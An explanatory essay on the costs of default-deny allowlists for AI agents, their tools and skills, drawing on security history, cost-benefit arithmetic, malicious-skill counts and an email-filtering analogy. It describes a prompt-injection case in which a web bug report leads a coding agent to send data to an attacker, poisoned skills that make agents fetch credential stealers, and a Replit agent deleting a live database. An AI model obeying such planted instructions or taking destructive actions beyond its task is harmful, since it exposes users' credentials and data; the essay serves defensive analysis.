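# The hidden costs of default-deny rules for AI agents and their tools

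## What is a default-deny rule, and where do AI agents meet one?

A default-deny rule refuses anything that nobody has explicitly approved in advance. The list of approved parties is called an allowlist. A blocklist is a list of parties to refuse, with everyone else allowed. The gatekeeper, who decides what goes on the list, can be a user, an employer, a platform or a website. Microsoft lets administrators choose whether Researcher, an AI agent that can operate a computer, can access all websites, only specified websites, or all except specified ones.

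The two kinds of list differ most in how they treat a newcomer, meaning a site, tool, sender or agent with no track record that the gatekeeper can see. A blocklist lets the newcomer in until somebody finds a reason to refuse it, while an allowlist keeps it out until somebody is willing to do the work of finding a reason to admit it. Either list will produce some mistakes. A false admission lets in a harmful party or allows a harmful action, and a false refusal turns away a harmless one. Default-deny reduces false admissions but increases false refusals, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many of each there are and how much harm each one does.

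The classic argument for default-deny rules comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper in which the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One principle, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, was "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should start from no access and then identify the conditions under which it grants some. They gave two main reasons. First, the designers of a large system will think too little about some of the objects in it, so "a default of lack of permission is safer". Second, errors are easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people it should admit, who notice quickly, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, and nobody may notice. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and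 Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

A false refusal is likely to be noticed when the person refused works on the same machine and can complain to whoever runs it, but much less likely when the refused party is a stranger. If an employer's list of allowed websites leaves out a small company's site, the company doesn't find out that anyone tried to visit, and the employer doesn't find out what the visit would have been worth. Such refusals can pile up for years without anyone counting them.

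Alongside fail-safe defaults, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed a principle called psychological acceptability. The interface must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply the protection correctly. If they have to translate their idea of what needs protecting into a very different language, they will make errors. A strict default conflicts with this principle whenever it creates work for the person who manages it, and AI agents can create a lot of that work.

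### What agents do, and why anyone restricts them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions for a user, such as running commands or using websites. OpenAI (2026) describes coding agents that review code repositories, run commands and use development tools, work that used to need a person at the keyboard. Agents get many of their abilities from MCP servers, which are programs that offer them tools through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol is an open standard for connecting AI models to data and software. A shop that publishes an MCP server can let an agent search its catalogue or place an order without clicking through web pages.

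Much of the worry about agents concerns prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads to divert it from its user's task. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for its Codex coding agent, gives a simple example. A user asks the agent to fix a bug and points it to a report on a web page. The report contains a command and a request to run it and provide the output. The agent runs the command, which sends the last commit message (a developer's note on the latest change to the code) to the attacker's server. An allowlist of sites doesn't make the agent harder to fool, but it does stop the message from reaching the attacker's server, as long as that server isn't on the list.

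### One booking, three gatekeepers

A default-deny rule can govern which sites an agent may reach, which tools it may use, or which agents a website admits. Suppose an employee asks an agent at work to book a trip through a small travel service that opened two months ago. The service is honest and has good ferry fares. It has a website and an MCP server that lets agents search and book.

The agent first has to reach the website. *Control which domains your AI agents can access*, an April 2026 guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows how an employer might control that. The agent's browser runs on a private network with no direct route to the internet, and all its outgoing traffic passes through a firewall. When the browser starts an encrypted connection, it sends the site's name in readable form. The firewall forwards the traffic if that name is on the allowlist and drops it otherwise.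 (A forged name can get traffic past this check, so AWS advises adding other filters.) The sample allowlist has six entries, including Wikipedia, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and two addresses for downloading Python software. The travel service is not on the list, so the agent's connection times out or returns an error, which can be hard for the agent to distinguish from a site that is down.

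One of the six entries, amazonaws.com, covers a vast range of things that Amazon hosts for other people, including public storage folders. AWS warns that the entry is broad and recommends a tighter arrangement. Approval by domain reflects the size of the host more than the honesty of its users, so the sample list allows storage that an attacker rents from Amazon but blocks a travel service on its own new domain.

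Approving a single site can also take several entries. Some of AWS's own documentation pages load parts from other domains, and may not display fully until an administrator adds those domains too. OpenAI concedes that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error". Codex's cloud tasks have no internet access by default once the agent takes over. For users who switch it on, OpenAI offers a list of about 70 domains, mostly places to download software, which helps a programmer a lot but doesn't help with the ferry trip.

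The agent may never get to try the travel service's address. Administrators can give Amazon's search tool for agents an allowlist of up to 100 domains, according to AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026). If the employer uses such a list and the travel service isn't on it, an agent searching for ferry fares won't find the service.

Suppose the employee persuades the IT department to approve the site. When the agent then tries the service's MCP server, a different list applies. GitHub, the code-hosting company, has built such controls for its Copilot coding assistant, and they work the same way whatever a server offers. GitHub's November 2025 announcement, *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*, described two policies that administrators could choose between. Under "Allow all", the default, the company's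 registry (a catalogue of MCP servers) is only advice, and developers can run any other server they like. Under "Registry only", the editor blocks every server that isn't in the registry. Developers could get around this block for servers on their own machines, because the software checked only the server's name and developers could edit the configuration.

The newer controls are much stricter. With GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*, released in August 2026, an employer can identify a remote server by its web address and a local one by the exact command that starts it. An approved local server no longer matches if somebody starts it with one extra argument. The policies also fail closed, so the software blocks any configuration that is malformed or that it cannot verify. If policies come from several layers, such as a file on the device and settings that GitHub delivers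 over the network, a server has to pass every layer.

GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, the reference manual for these controls, defines the effective allowlist as the intersection of all the lists. As a hypothetical example, if three layers each list 80% of the honest servers a developer might want, and their omissions are unrelated, the developer can run 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of them, or about 51%. Real administrators probably copy from one another, which would make the loss smaller, but an extra list can never restore a server that another list left out. The reason for intersecting the lists is that the same multiplication reduces the number of harmful servers admitted. If each layer would independently admit one harmful server in ten, all three together would admit one in a thousand.

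So one sympathetic administrator may not be enough for the travel service. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, which covers the VS Code editor, even a server listed in the company's registry stays blocked unless it matches the managed allowlist. GitHub's built-in servers, however, remain available even when an employer sets the allowlist to empty.

If the travel service clears all of this, the agent still has to open the ferry operator's website to finish the booking. That website may refuse the agent, because some websites block automated visitors. According to Known Agents' *What is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser?*, Amazon's browser for agents includes its product name in the text that identifies it to websites, so websites can recognise it. AWS tells customers that an "access forbidden" error on an approved domain is usually caused by bot detection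 at the destination. Neither the employee nor the employer can change the ferry operator's rules.

### Refuse, ask, or hand over the decision

When a request is not on the list, a gatekeeper can respond in three ways. It can refuse. It can show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve or refuse that one action before it happens. Or it can use automated review, in which a model or program decides instead of a person.

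OpenAI uses all of these to run Codex internally. Its network policy lets the agent reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones (the published example is the text-sharing site pastebin.com) and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. When a planned action would exceed those limits, a separate agent reviews it along with the recent context. This reviewer can approve low-risk actions by itself, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation.

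The simplest answer is to refuse the request, though products differ in how visible they make the refusal. When the firewall around GitHub's cloud agent blocks a request, GitHub attaches a warning to the proposed code change that shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A developer can see a false refusal there and get it corrected, much as Saltzer and Schroeder expected. *Agent tool governance*, from the rival code-hosting company GitLab, describes a less visible design. If an administrator sets a tool to "Always Deny", the agent can't see it and the user never gets a prompt. The agent receives an error if its plan requires the tool, but it will usually plan without a tool it can't see, so a mistaken entry could go unnoticed for a long time.

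Asking a person for approval keeps the strict default while letting legitimate unlisted actions through. But it leads to a great many questions, because an allowlist is short and the range of things an agent might do is enormous. Under GitHub's settings, once an employer has defined any permission rule, a supported operation that matches none of the rules requires approval by default. If the employer has marked an operation "ask", GitHub prompts the user every time the agent requests it, regardless of the user's earlier answers. GitLab's default settings let agents read freely but require them to ask before using any tool that writes or deletes.

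For the ferry trip, rules like these might require the employee to approve the travel site, a second domain that supplies its images, the MCP server, the seat reservation, the form with the passenger's details and the payment. That makes six prompts for an errand the employee had already requested in one sentence. Only the payment and perhaps the passenger's details deserve much thought. The employee has never seen the image domain and has no way to judge it, and refusing it may break the page. Because approving is nearly always the right answer, it becomes a habit. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that leads people to approve repeated prompts without checking them. OpenAI says its automated reviewer is meant to reduce interruptions, so at least one developer of agents considered the number of prompts a problem worth solving.

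Default-deny therefore offers protection but has three drawbacks: exclusion, reflexive approval and circumvention. Exclusion harms newcomers like the travel service and the people who would have used them. Reflexive approval means that the gatekeeper is interrupted but little gets checked. Circumvention happens when people bypass a rule that gets in their way. GitHub's manual describes a switch that lets employers disable "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs commands, opens files and fetches web pages without asking anyone. An employer needs that switch only if some of its staff would otherwise turn the mode on.

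## What does default-deny protect, and when does it cost more than it saves?

These drawbacks may be worth accepting if the alternative is worse. Marcus Ranum, a security engineer who had written a firewall product in 1994, made the best-known argument that it is. His 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* put "default permit", the opposite of default-deny, at the top of the list. Early network administrators turned off three risky services and let all other traffic in. When somebody found a flaw in a fourth service, the administrators had to decide whether to block that one too before an attacker used the flaw. Ranum thought this condemned them to a permanent arms race.

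Marcus Ranum's 2005 essay "The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security" lists "enumerating badness", or trying to identify everything that should be blocked, second. A typical antivirus program at the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate applications on his own computer. It's much easier to keep track of the 30, and a computer that runs only those will also block new viruses that aren't on any blocklist yet.

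When executives told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every application in use, he asked how they could call themselves chief technology officers if they had no idea what their technology was doing. That is a good answer when whoever sets the rules owns what the rules protect. Ranum once persuaded a client to list every valid address on its website and divert all other requests. The client could make a complete list because it owned the pages.

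Default-deny works less well for AI agents. When an employee asks an agent to find ferry fares, neither the employee nor the IT department knows which sites the agent will need. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users can't specify every permission in advance, because new sub-goals come up while the agent works.

But vetting has become harder since 2005. Many agents now use skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with helper programs, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. A skill runs on the user's machine and can access whatever the user can. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, introduced the format in October 2025. By January 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, neither of which vetted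 its listings. At ten minutes per skill, one full-time reviewer would need about eight years to read them all.

### What a false admission can do

Postmark delivers email for other businesses. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to the company published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the attack, the developer had copied Postmark's code. Postmark says the impostor built trust over 15 versions. The sixteenth added one line, which sent a blind copy of every email to the developer. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 total downloads.

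The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but machines that already had it kept leaking email until their owners removed it. Nobody can take back a password reset or an internal memo once a stranger has a copy, whereas a gatekeeper can correct a mistaken refusal later by adding an entry to an allowlist. That difference is a large part of the case for default-deny.

Default-deny would not have stopped this attack automatically, though. A reviewer who inspected any of the first 15 versions would have found a working email tool. Approving only that version would have kept the sixteenth out, but approving the tool by name would have let it in. A domain allowlist would probably have failed too, because the stolen copies left as ordinary emails through Postmark, which any company using the tool would have had to allow.

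A network allowlist would have done much better against a campaign in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a look-alike account. The copies were still clean when they began getting installs on the registry skills.sh on July 5. On July 11 the attacker added instructions that led agents to download and run a credential-stealing program. The program searched more than 100 file locations for passwords and access keys, then sent what it found to a domain the attacker had registered on July 2. An employer would have had no reason to approve that domain, so a default-deny firewall would have blocked both the download and the theft.

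The skills were among the most popular on the registry for much of the month. Their displayed install counts totaled more than 1.7 million, though that includes repeat installs and the number of victims is unknown. The hosting companies removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, but by then they had been malicious for three weeks. The same attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, where defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. So a blocklist can work quickly where enough people are watching, but skill registries are new and fewer people seem to watch them.

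Default-deny can also limit harm when there is no attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute the incident to settings that gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task. A blocklist of malicious parties wouldn't have helped, because the agent was the user's own.

The NVIDIA AI Red Team's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats blocking network access, except to known-good destinations, as mandatory for coding agents. For actions that no rule covers, it recommends default-deny with case-by-case approval by the user. It recommends that the software never remember an approval, because an attacker can later exploit a legitimate one. But NVIDIA also warns of approval fatigue, which asking every time seems likely to make worse.

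### When is it worth letting a stranger in?

These cases show that admitting a dishonest stranger can do great harm. Whether it's worth refusing every stranger also depends on how rare such cases are and what the honest strangers had to offer.

A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose an unlisted party is harmful with probability p. If it is harmful, admitting it causes a loss L, and if it is honest, admitting it brings a benefit B. Refusing is worth zero. Admitting is worth, on average,

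(1 − p)B − pL

This is positive when p is below B/(B + L). If a harmful tool does 99 times as much harm as a harmless one does good, the gatekeeper should admit unknown tools only when fewer than one in 100 is harmful.

The gatekeeper can also ask a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer catches a share c of harmful requests, each review costs an amount a in attention, and the reviewer never refuses an honest request. Asking is then worth

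(1 − p)B − p(1 − c)L − a

This example uses illustrative values: one stranger in 100 is harmful (p = 0.01), an honest one brings a benefit of 1, and a review costs 0.05. The table compares a moderate loss with a severe one.

| Choice | L = 50 | L = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Admit without asking | +0.49 | −4.01 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 10% | +0.49 | −3.56 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 90% | +0.89 | +0.44 |

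When the loss is 50, a gatekeeper who refuses everyone gives up 0.49 per stranger. The careless reviewer adds nothing here, because the time spent exactly offsets the small reduction in harm. The careful reviewer does better than both the gatekeeper and the careless reviewer.

When the loss is 500, admitting everyone is a terrible choice, and asking the careless reviewer is nearly as bad. The company pays for the interruptions and still lets in nine out of ten attackers, so it would do better to refuse everyone. With the careful reviewer, asking is the best choice. Asking beats refusing once the reviewer catches more than about 81% of attackers. Whether a permission prompt is better than refusal therefore depends on how well people actually check, which experiments have to measure.

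The assumption that the reviewer never refuses an honest request is optimistic. If the careful reviewer also refused 44% of honest requests in the severe case, the whole gain would disappear. A reviewer can reach a high catch rate just by refusing a lot, so the catch rate means little without the share of honest requests it refuses.

L also varies within a single errand, from very small for reading the ferry timetable to large for making the payment. A gatekeeper who applies one rule to both will be too strict about the first or too lax about the second.

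### How many strangers are harmful?

Researchers have tried to count malicious skills. Liu and colleagues searched their 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran those in isolated environments planted with fake credentials, and two of the researchers reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces and confirmed 131, or 0.1%. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed cases among roughly 150,000 skills, or just under 0.3%. These counts are minimums, since a scan can miss malicious skills.

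Other counts are far higher. ClawHub is a community marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messages. Koi audited all 2,857 skills there in early 2026 and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. The security firm Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks. Koi sells protection against such tools, so it has an interest in alarming people, but it published the names of the skills it counted.

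The collection that Liu and colleagues studied had about 626 other skills for every malicious one. If someone chose a skill at random from it, refusing would make sense only if a malicious skill did more than 626 times as much harm as an honest one did good. On ClawHub, at the time of Koi's first audit, that threshold was about seven times. A person could reasonably try unknown skills from Liu's collection for small conveniences and refuse everything from ClawHub.

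Most of the gap may come from a few attackers. Koi attributed 335 of its 341 malicious skills to what looked like a single campaign. Without that campaign, 6 of the remaining 2,522 skills were malicious, or 0.24%, which is close to what the large scans found. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1% of their malicious skills to one actor, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub reflected a few large campaigns. So p can rise from a fraction of a percent one month to above ten percent the next because one person uploaded several hundred malicious skills.

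These are also shares of what the registries list, and users don't choose skills at random. People who stick to well-known skills may face a much lower risk than these shares suggest. The risk may also be higher, as it was for anyone who picked a skill from the trending page of skills.sh in July 2026.

### Why nobody counts the false refusals

The losses from false admissions are fairly easy to find. For the postmark-mcp package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in the public software vulnerability database OSV, gives the exact version in which the package turned malicious. Zenity could date its attacker's first upload to the minute. Refused tools leave no comparable record, and making one would be laborious because somebody would have to work out which of them were legitimate.

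Researchers occasionally check by hand whether flagged skills are malicious. The scanner in *MalSkills* flagged 620 skills, and two experienced reviewers examined every one and confirmed 400. A registry that blocked everything the scanner flagged would have wrongly turned away the other 220. Without the manual review, those 220 would have looked like correct blocks.

Incentives make the problem worse. An administrator who approves a malicious tool has to explain it to the whole company, but the harm from refusing a good tool falls on the employee who loses an afternoon doing the job by hand and the developer who loses a customer. Suppose, in the moderate case above, the administrator feels the full loss of 50 but only a tenth of the benefit. Admitting an unknown tool is worth +0.49 to everyone together but about −0.40 to the administrator, who will sensibly refuse.

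Incentives can also favor allowing too much. A new marketplace gains from every skill it lists, while its users bear most of the loss from a bad one. An employee who installs a skill to save an hour may risk the employer's credentials. Employers therefore have good reason to want some control over which skills are allowed, even if they tend to allow too few.

Strict rules take up people's time, and Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained why organisations overlook this. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he argued that computer users who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. Everyone who follows the advice has to make an effort every day, but it only benefits the few who would otherwise have become victims. If an attack does harm H to each victim, and the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of being a victim by Δp, then the advice is worth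 following only if Δp × H exceeds the burden of a year's effort.

If an attack hits 1% of users each year and takes ten hours of each victim's time, even advice that prevented it completely would be worth at most 0.98 seconds of each user's day. Herley also considered the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into giving up their passwords. If the 180 million American adults then online had each spent a minute a day on this, their time would have been worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, while direct phishing losses in the United States were about $60 million.

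The same calculation works for permission prompts. A worker who spends a minute a day answering them gives up about six hours a year. Suppose that without the prompts, 1% of these workers would have a serious incident each year. If the prompts prevented every incident, they would be worthwhile only if the average incident did damage equal to more than about 608 hours of work. If they prevented one in ten, the figure would be about 6,080 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. The theft of a company's cloud credentials could easily do that much damage, but a spoiled draft or a wrong ferry booking does not. Herley's argument therefore doesn't rule out prompts for agents, but it suggests reserving them for actions that could do serious damage.

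His figures probably understate the value of caution somewhat. The phishing rate he used, 0.37% of users a year, came from a time when banks, browsers and some wary users were already stopping attacks. If everyone had relaxed, the rate might have gone up. But he was right that organisations tend to treat their users' time as free, and he noticed that they rarely withdraw advice. He wrote that withdrawing it is "all cost and no benefit" for the person who has to decide. An administrator deciding whether to loosen an allowlist is in much the same position.

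### How far to trust the model

TaoSecurity's *Marcus Ranum Highlights from USENIX Class* (2007) records Ranum dismissing a standard formula, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and the value of an asset, as one wild guess times another. His objection applies to the arithmetic here too, since the published estimates of p for skills differ by a factor of more than 100, and estimates of L are likely to be no better. But a gatekeeper who refuses everything is also relying on a guess, though an unstated one. Refusing a tool that has a 1% chance of being harmful is a bet that the harm would be at least 99 times the benefit. That seems a good bet for a tool that can read the company's email, but not for a site that lists ferry times.

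Averages can also mislead when a single loss is very large. The model treats one loss of 500 as no worse than 500 losses of 1, but a small company might survive the many small losses and not the large one. Such a company has good reason to be stricter than the model implies.

A harder problem is that p depends on the policy. Attackers go where they can get in, so a permissive rule that was safe last month may attract them. In the moderate case, admitting strangers is worth +0.49 when 1% are harmful, but −5.12 when 12% are, which is about the share Koi found on ClawHub. A gatekeeper who measured p under a strict rule and then relaxed the rule could be badly wrong. Blocking attackers one at a time may not bring p back down, since they can return under new names. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) notes that they often upload many malicious skills at a time,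 so its count of 76 confirmed cases on ClawHub would be out of date by publication.

Still, p can fall. By February 16, 2026, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, more than twice its first count. But the marketplace had grown even faster, to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%.

In the model, refusal is also final, but a gatekeeper can refuse now and look again later. Ranum strongly favoured waiting. He admired an executive whose plan for a wireless network was to wait two years and then hire somebody who had already built one at a larger company. By then other people would have found the problems, and the equipment would be cheaper. This is excellent advice for any one employer, but it relies on other employers being less patient. If most of them wait, a travel service that opened two months ago gets few customers and builds no track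 record, and it may close before anyone is ready to approve it.

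## Why did email filters turn away honest new senders?

Each employer loses little by waiting, but if they all wait, they can ruin the newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (1999) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that a community of strangers can't do much better if anyone with a bad record can drop it by taking a new name. Email is a good test of their theory because a new address costs next to nothing and mail providers have been deciding for decades how to treat unknown senders.

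### A game with free name changes

Friedman and Resnick imagine a large group playing a game in rounds. In each round, the players form random pairs, and each player either cooperates or defects. The table gives the payoffs, with the player's own payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma: a player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but nobody can see who is using it.

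If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everyone cooperating: cooperate with everybody except those who broke the rule in the last round. A player who cheats gains 1 but loses 2 in the next round, so anyone who will probably still be playing then does better by cooperating.

If players can change names for free, one can cheat and return under a new name as a newcomer whom everybody trusts. The group could still welcome newcomers if it threatened to stop cooperating for good after a single defection. But then one malicious player, or one honest player who hit the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody, and in a large group somebody makes a mistake in nearly every round.

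A sturdier arrangement is to make newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Newcomers cooperate, but established players sometimes defect against them, which gives the established player 2 and the newcomer −1. A cheat who changes names has to go through this again, so a good name becomes worth keeping. Friedman and Resnick saw this already happening online, where an eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's check to clear but ship to a veteran at once. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send a card first and risk getting nothing back.

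How harsh do the dues have to be? Suppose established players demand them in a fraction q of rounds. Someone who cheats gains 1 now and, with probability 1 − α, is still around next round and has to come back as a newcomer. In a round with dues, meeting an established player costs the returning cheat 2 (a payoff of −1 instead of 1). Meeting another newcomer costs 1, because an established player could have taken dues from that person. Newcomers make up about a fraction α of the group, so the expected cost of having cheated is

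(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = q(1 − α)(2 − α)

Cheating stops paying when this reaches 1, so the smallest workable q is 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), q is about 0.58, so established players have to mistreat newcomers more than half the time. Each time they do, the pair gets a total of 1 instead of 2. The average loss per player is α(1 − α)q, which simplifies to α/(2 − α). Here that is about 5.3% of what full cooperation would produce. The loss grows with turnover, from about 0.5% when one player in a hundred leaves each round to about 14% when a quarter do.

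Newcomers lose much more than average. When α is 0.1, a newcomer's first round is worth about −0.05, compared with 1 for someone everybody trusts. People who stay can collect dues from later newcomers and so recover about half of what they lost, but people who leave straight away recover nothing.

Friedman and Resnick's main theorem is about equilibria, which are arrangements that nobody can gain by departing from alone. It shows that no equilibrium reaches any given average payoff even slightly above 1 − α/(2 − α) if α is below 0.3, mistakes are rare enough, and the group is large enough that somebody still makes a mistake in most rounds. A few malicious players have the same effect as occasional mistakes.

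The proof depends on veterans expecting to do enough better than newcomers that nobody gains by cheating and starting again. The most efficient way to create that gap is for veterans to defect against newcomers, since each defection lowers the newcomer's payoff and raises the veteran's. Letting newcomers start with small stakes is less efficient, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

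Refusing a stranger's email has the same defect. An honest sender loses a reader and the recipient gains nothing, so the game probably understates the loss in email. But the game also assumes that everyone cheats whenever they would gain from it. Many people wouldn't, and a group made up mostly of such people could safely be less suspicious.

### Charging for a name, or issuing only one

A group could stop mistreating newcomers by charging an entry fee for each name instead. The fee deters cheats for the same reason the dues do, and the money isn't wasted. But if the group shares the fees among the players, people who stay briefly never earn theirs back, and others may stay just to collect a share. If the group doesn't share them, the fee still shuts out anyone who can't afford it.

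Friedman and Resnick illustrate the problem using players who value money differently. Suppose α is 0.1, so an average stay lasts ten rounds and is worth at most 10, and a wealthy player minds losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as a poor one does. To cancel a wealthy cheat's gain of 1, the fee would have to be about 111, since 0.9 × 0.01 × 111 is roughly 1. A poor player wouldn't pay more than 10, so any fee the poor player would accept is too low to deter the wealthy one from cheating.

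Their preferred remedy is to give each person one identifier that they can never replace within a given arena, such as a set of support groups or an auction site. An intermediary checks each person's identity and makes sure nobody gets a second identifier. Players then distrust anyone without one, and can trust an honest newcomer from the first round.

Friedman and Resnick describe a cryptographic method that lets an intermediary certify an identifier without seeing it, so the identifier needn't reveal who anyone is. It works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, where the signature goes through to the letter. The method needs a reliable way to check people's real identities, and someone could still cheat by borrowing a friend's. The intermediary would also have to be a monopoly, because otherwise rival issuers could each give the same person an identifier.

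Somebody also has to decide how large an arena should be. In a larger arena, a cheat's bad reputation is known in more places, but members' other activity is visible in more places too. A member of an education forum may not want people there to read what they wrote in a political forum. Email has never had an identifier of this kind, but it has had many dues, a few fees, and some attempts to keep strangers out altogether.

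### Making strangers prove themselves

A few mail systems have used default-deny, usually in a form called challenge-response. The system delivers mail from senders on the user's allowlist (researchers who studied these systems call it a whitelist). It holds mail from anyone else and sends back a challenge, such as a puzzle that is easy for a person but hard for a program. If the sender solves it, the system delivers the message and adds the sender to the list. Templeton, in *Proper principles for Challenge/Response anti-spam systems*, describes writing one of the earliest such programs in 1997. Krim (2003) reported in the Washington Post that EarthLink, a large American internet provider, was about to offer test versions to its five million subscribers.

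Erickson, Casado and McKeown (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Whitelisting*, built a mail service of this kind that more than 120 people used over two years. Almost no spam reached their inboxes, and the system misclassified less than 1% of legitimate mail. Most of the work of managing the lists came in the first three weeks, and after that users made about one change a day.

In *Measurement and Evaluation of a Real World Deployment of a Challenge-Response Spam Filter*, Isacenkova and Balzarotti (2011) studied a commercial product on a much larger scale, using data from 47 companies over six months in 2010. The data covered 19,426 users and about 90 million incoming messages. The companies' mail servers rejected most of these immediately, usually because the recipient didn't exist. Of the remaining messages, about 11.6 million came from senders who were not on any list. Ordinary spam filters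 removed most of those, and the system sent 4.3 million challenges in reply to the rest.

Mail servers accepted only 49% of the challenges. Recipients left 94% of those unopened and solved about 4%. In the earlier trial by Erickson and colleagues, about half had gone unsolved. Spammers forge return addresses, so most of the company's challenges went to addresses that didn't exist or to people who had never written to it. The 4% solve rate therefore doesn't show how many honest strangers gave up.

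The messages that the companies' own users released are a better clue to the false refusals. Each user got a daily digest of held messages and could release any of them. Users released 55,850 messages this way, and senders released another 150,809 by solving challenges. So about 27% of these roughly 207,000 messages got through only because the recipient released them. The system deleted any message still held after 30 days, so nobody knows how many wanted messages were lost.

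People already on the list sent 94% of the mail that reached users' inboxes, and all of it arrived immediately. Half of the remaining 6% arrived within 30 minutes, and only 0.6% of all delivered mail was more than a day late. Spam got past the system about once per 10,000 challenges.

Those averages make default-deny look better than it is, because strangers send little of the mail but suffer nearly all of the mistakes. Suppose a system loses 1% of legitimate mail, all of it from strangers, and strangers send 6% of the legitimate mail that does arrive. Out of 1,000 legitimate messages, it loses 10 and delivers about 59 from strangers, so a stranger's message has about a one in seven chance of being lost. The two studies used different systems, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a filter with a 1% overall error rate can lose a much larger share of legitimate mail from new senders.

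Some honest senders can't answer a challenge. A receipt from an online shop or a notice from a mailing list comes from a program, and no one is there to solve a puzzle. *SPAM* (2011), a survey of technical and legal responses to junk mail, describes a deadlock between two strangers who both use challenge-response. Each system holds the other's challenge, so neither person sees one. Other senders could answer but don't, and Ask Leo!'s *Why I (Still) Don’t Like Challenge/Response Spam Blockers* warns that friends may never click the link, in which case their mail never arrives.

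Advocates of challenge-response often didn't count such cases as errors and claimed that it had no false refusals. Science 2.0 objected that this was true only by their definition, which treated any sender who didn't respond as having failed a fair test. In 2007 the consultancy Brockmann & Company gave challenge-response a "spam index" of 160, where lower was better, against 316 to 442 for other kinds of filter. According to Virus Bulletin's *Study promotes challenge-response for anti-spam* (2007), the index measured things such as the spam in people's inboxes and the time they spent on it and on each false refusal. Anti-spam experts disputed both the method and the researchers' neutrality. An index based mainly on the recipient's time will favor a filter that shifts work to the sender.

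Isacenkova and Balzarotti estimated that up to 8.7% of the messages reaching the filter could also have triggered a challenge to an innocent person whose address a spammer had forged. Such challenges are themselves unwanted mail. Some of them hit addresses that blocklist operators maintain as traps, which can make the server that sent them look like a spammer's. Over 132 days of checks, three quarters of the companies' challenge servers never appeared on a blocklist, but four spent between 17 and 129 days on at least one.

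### Why most filters keep score instead

Most mail providers are less strict and accept mail from strangers by default, though they screen it closely. Their filters score a message on its content, its sender's history and other signals, then deliver it, put it in the spam folder or refuse it. Some servers also briefly turn away unfamiliar senders to see whether they try again, a practice called greylisting. Complaints about ordinary email filtering are therefore weaker evidence about strict allowlists than the two challenge-response studies are.

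Scoring also rejects some legitimate mail. In *Re: Reliable Email*, Garriss, Kaminsky and colleagues argued that content filters had "converted the spam problem into a false positive one". The filters spared people from sorting through junk, but senders could no longer be sure their messages would arrive.

Email filters had understandable reasons to suspect new senders. Isacenkova and Balzarotti cite an estimate from the security company Symantec that spam made up 89.1% of all email in 2010. In their own data, senders or recipients vouched for only about 1.8% of the 11.6 million messages from unlisted senders. By the break-even formula for admitting strangers, letting them all in would have made sense only if the benefit of a wanted message was more than about 55 times the harm of a spam message. A job offer may well meet that threshold if a spam message takes only two seconds to delete.

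A filter that turns away one in seven honest new senders might be acceptable when almost all new senders are spammers. Harmful agent skills can each do great damage, but the large registry scans found few of them. A filter with the same error rate would therefore block many good skills for each bad one it stopped.

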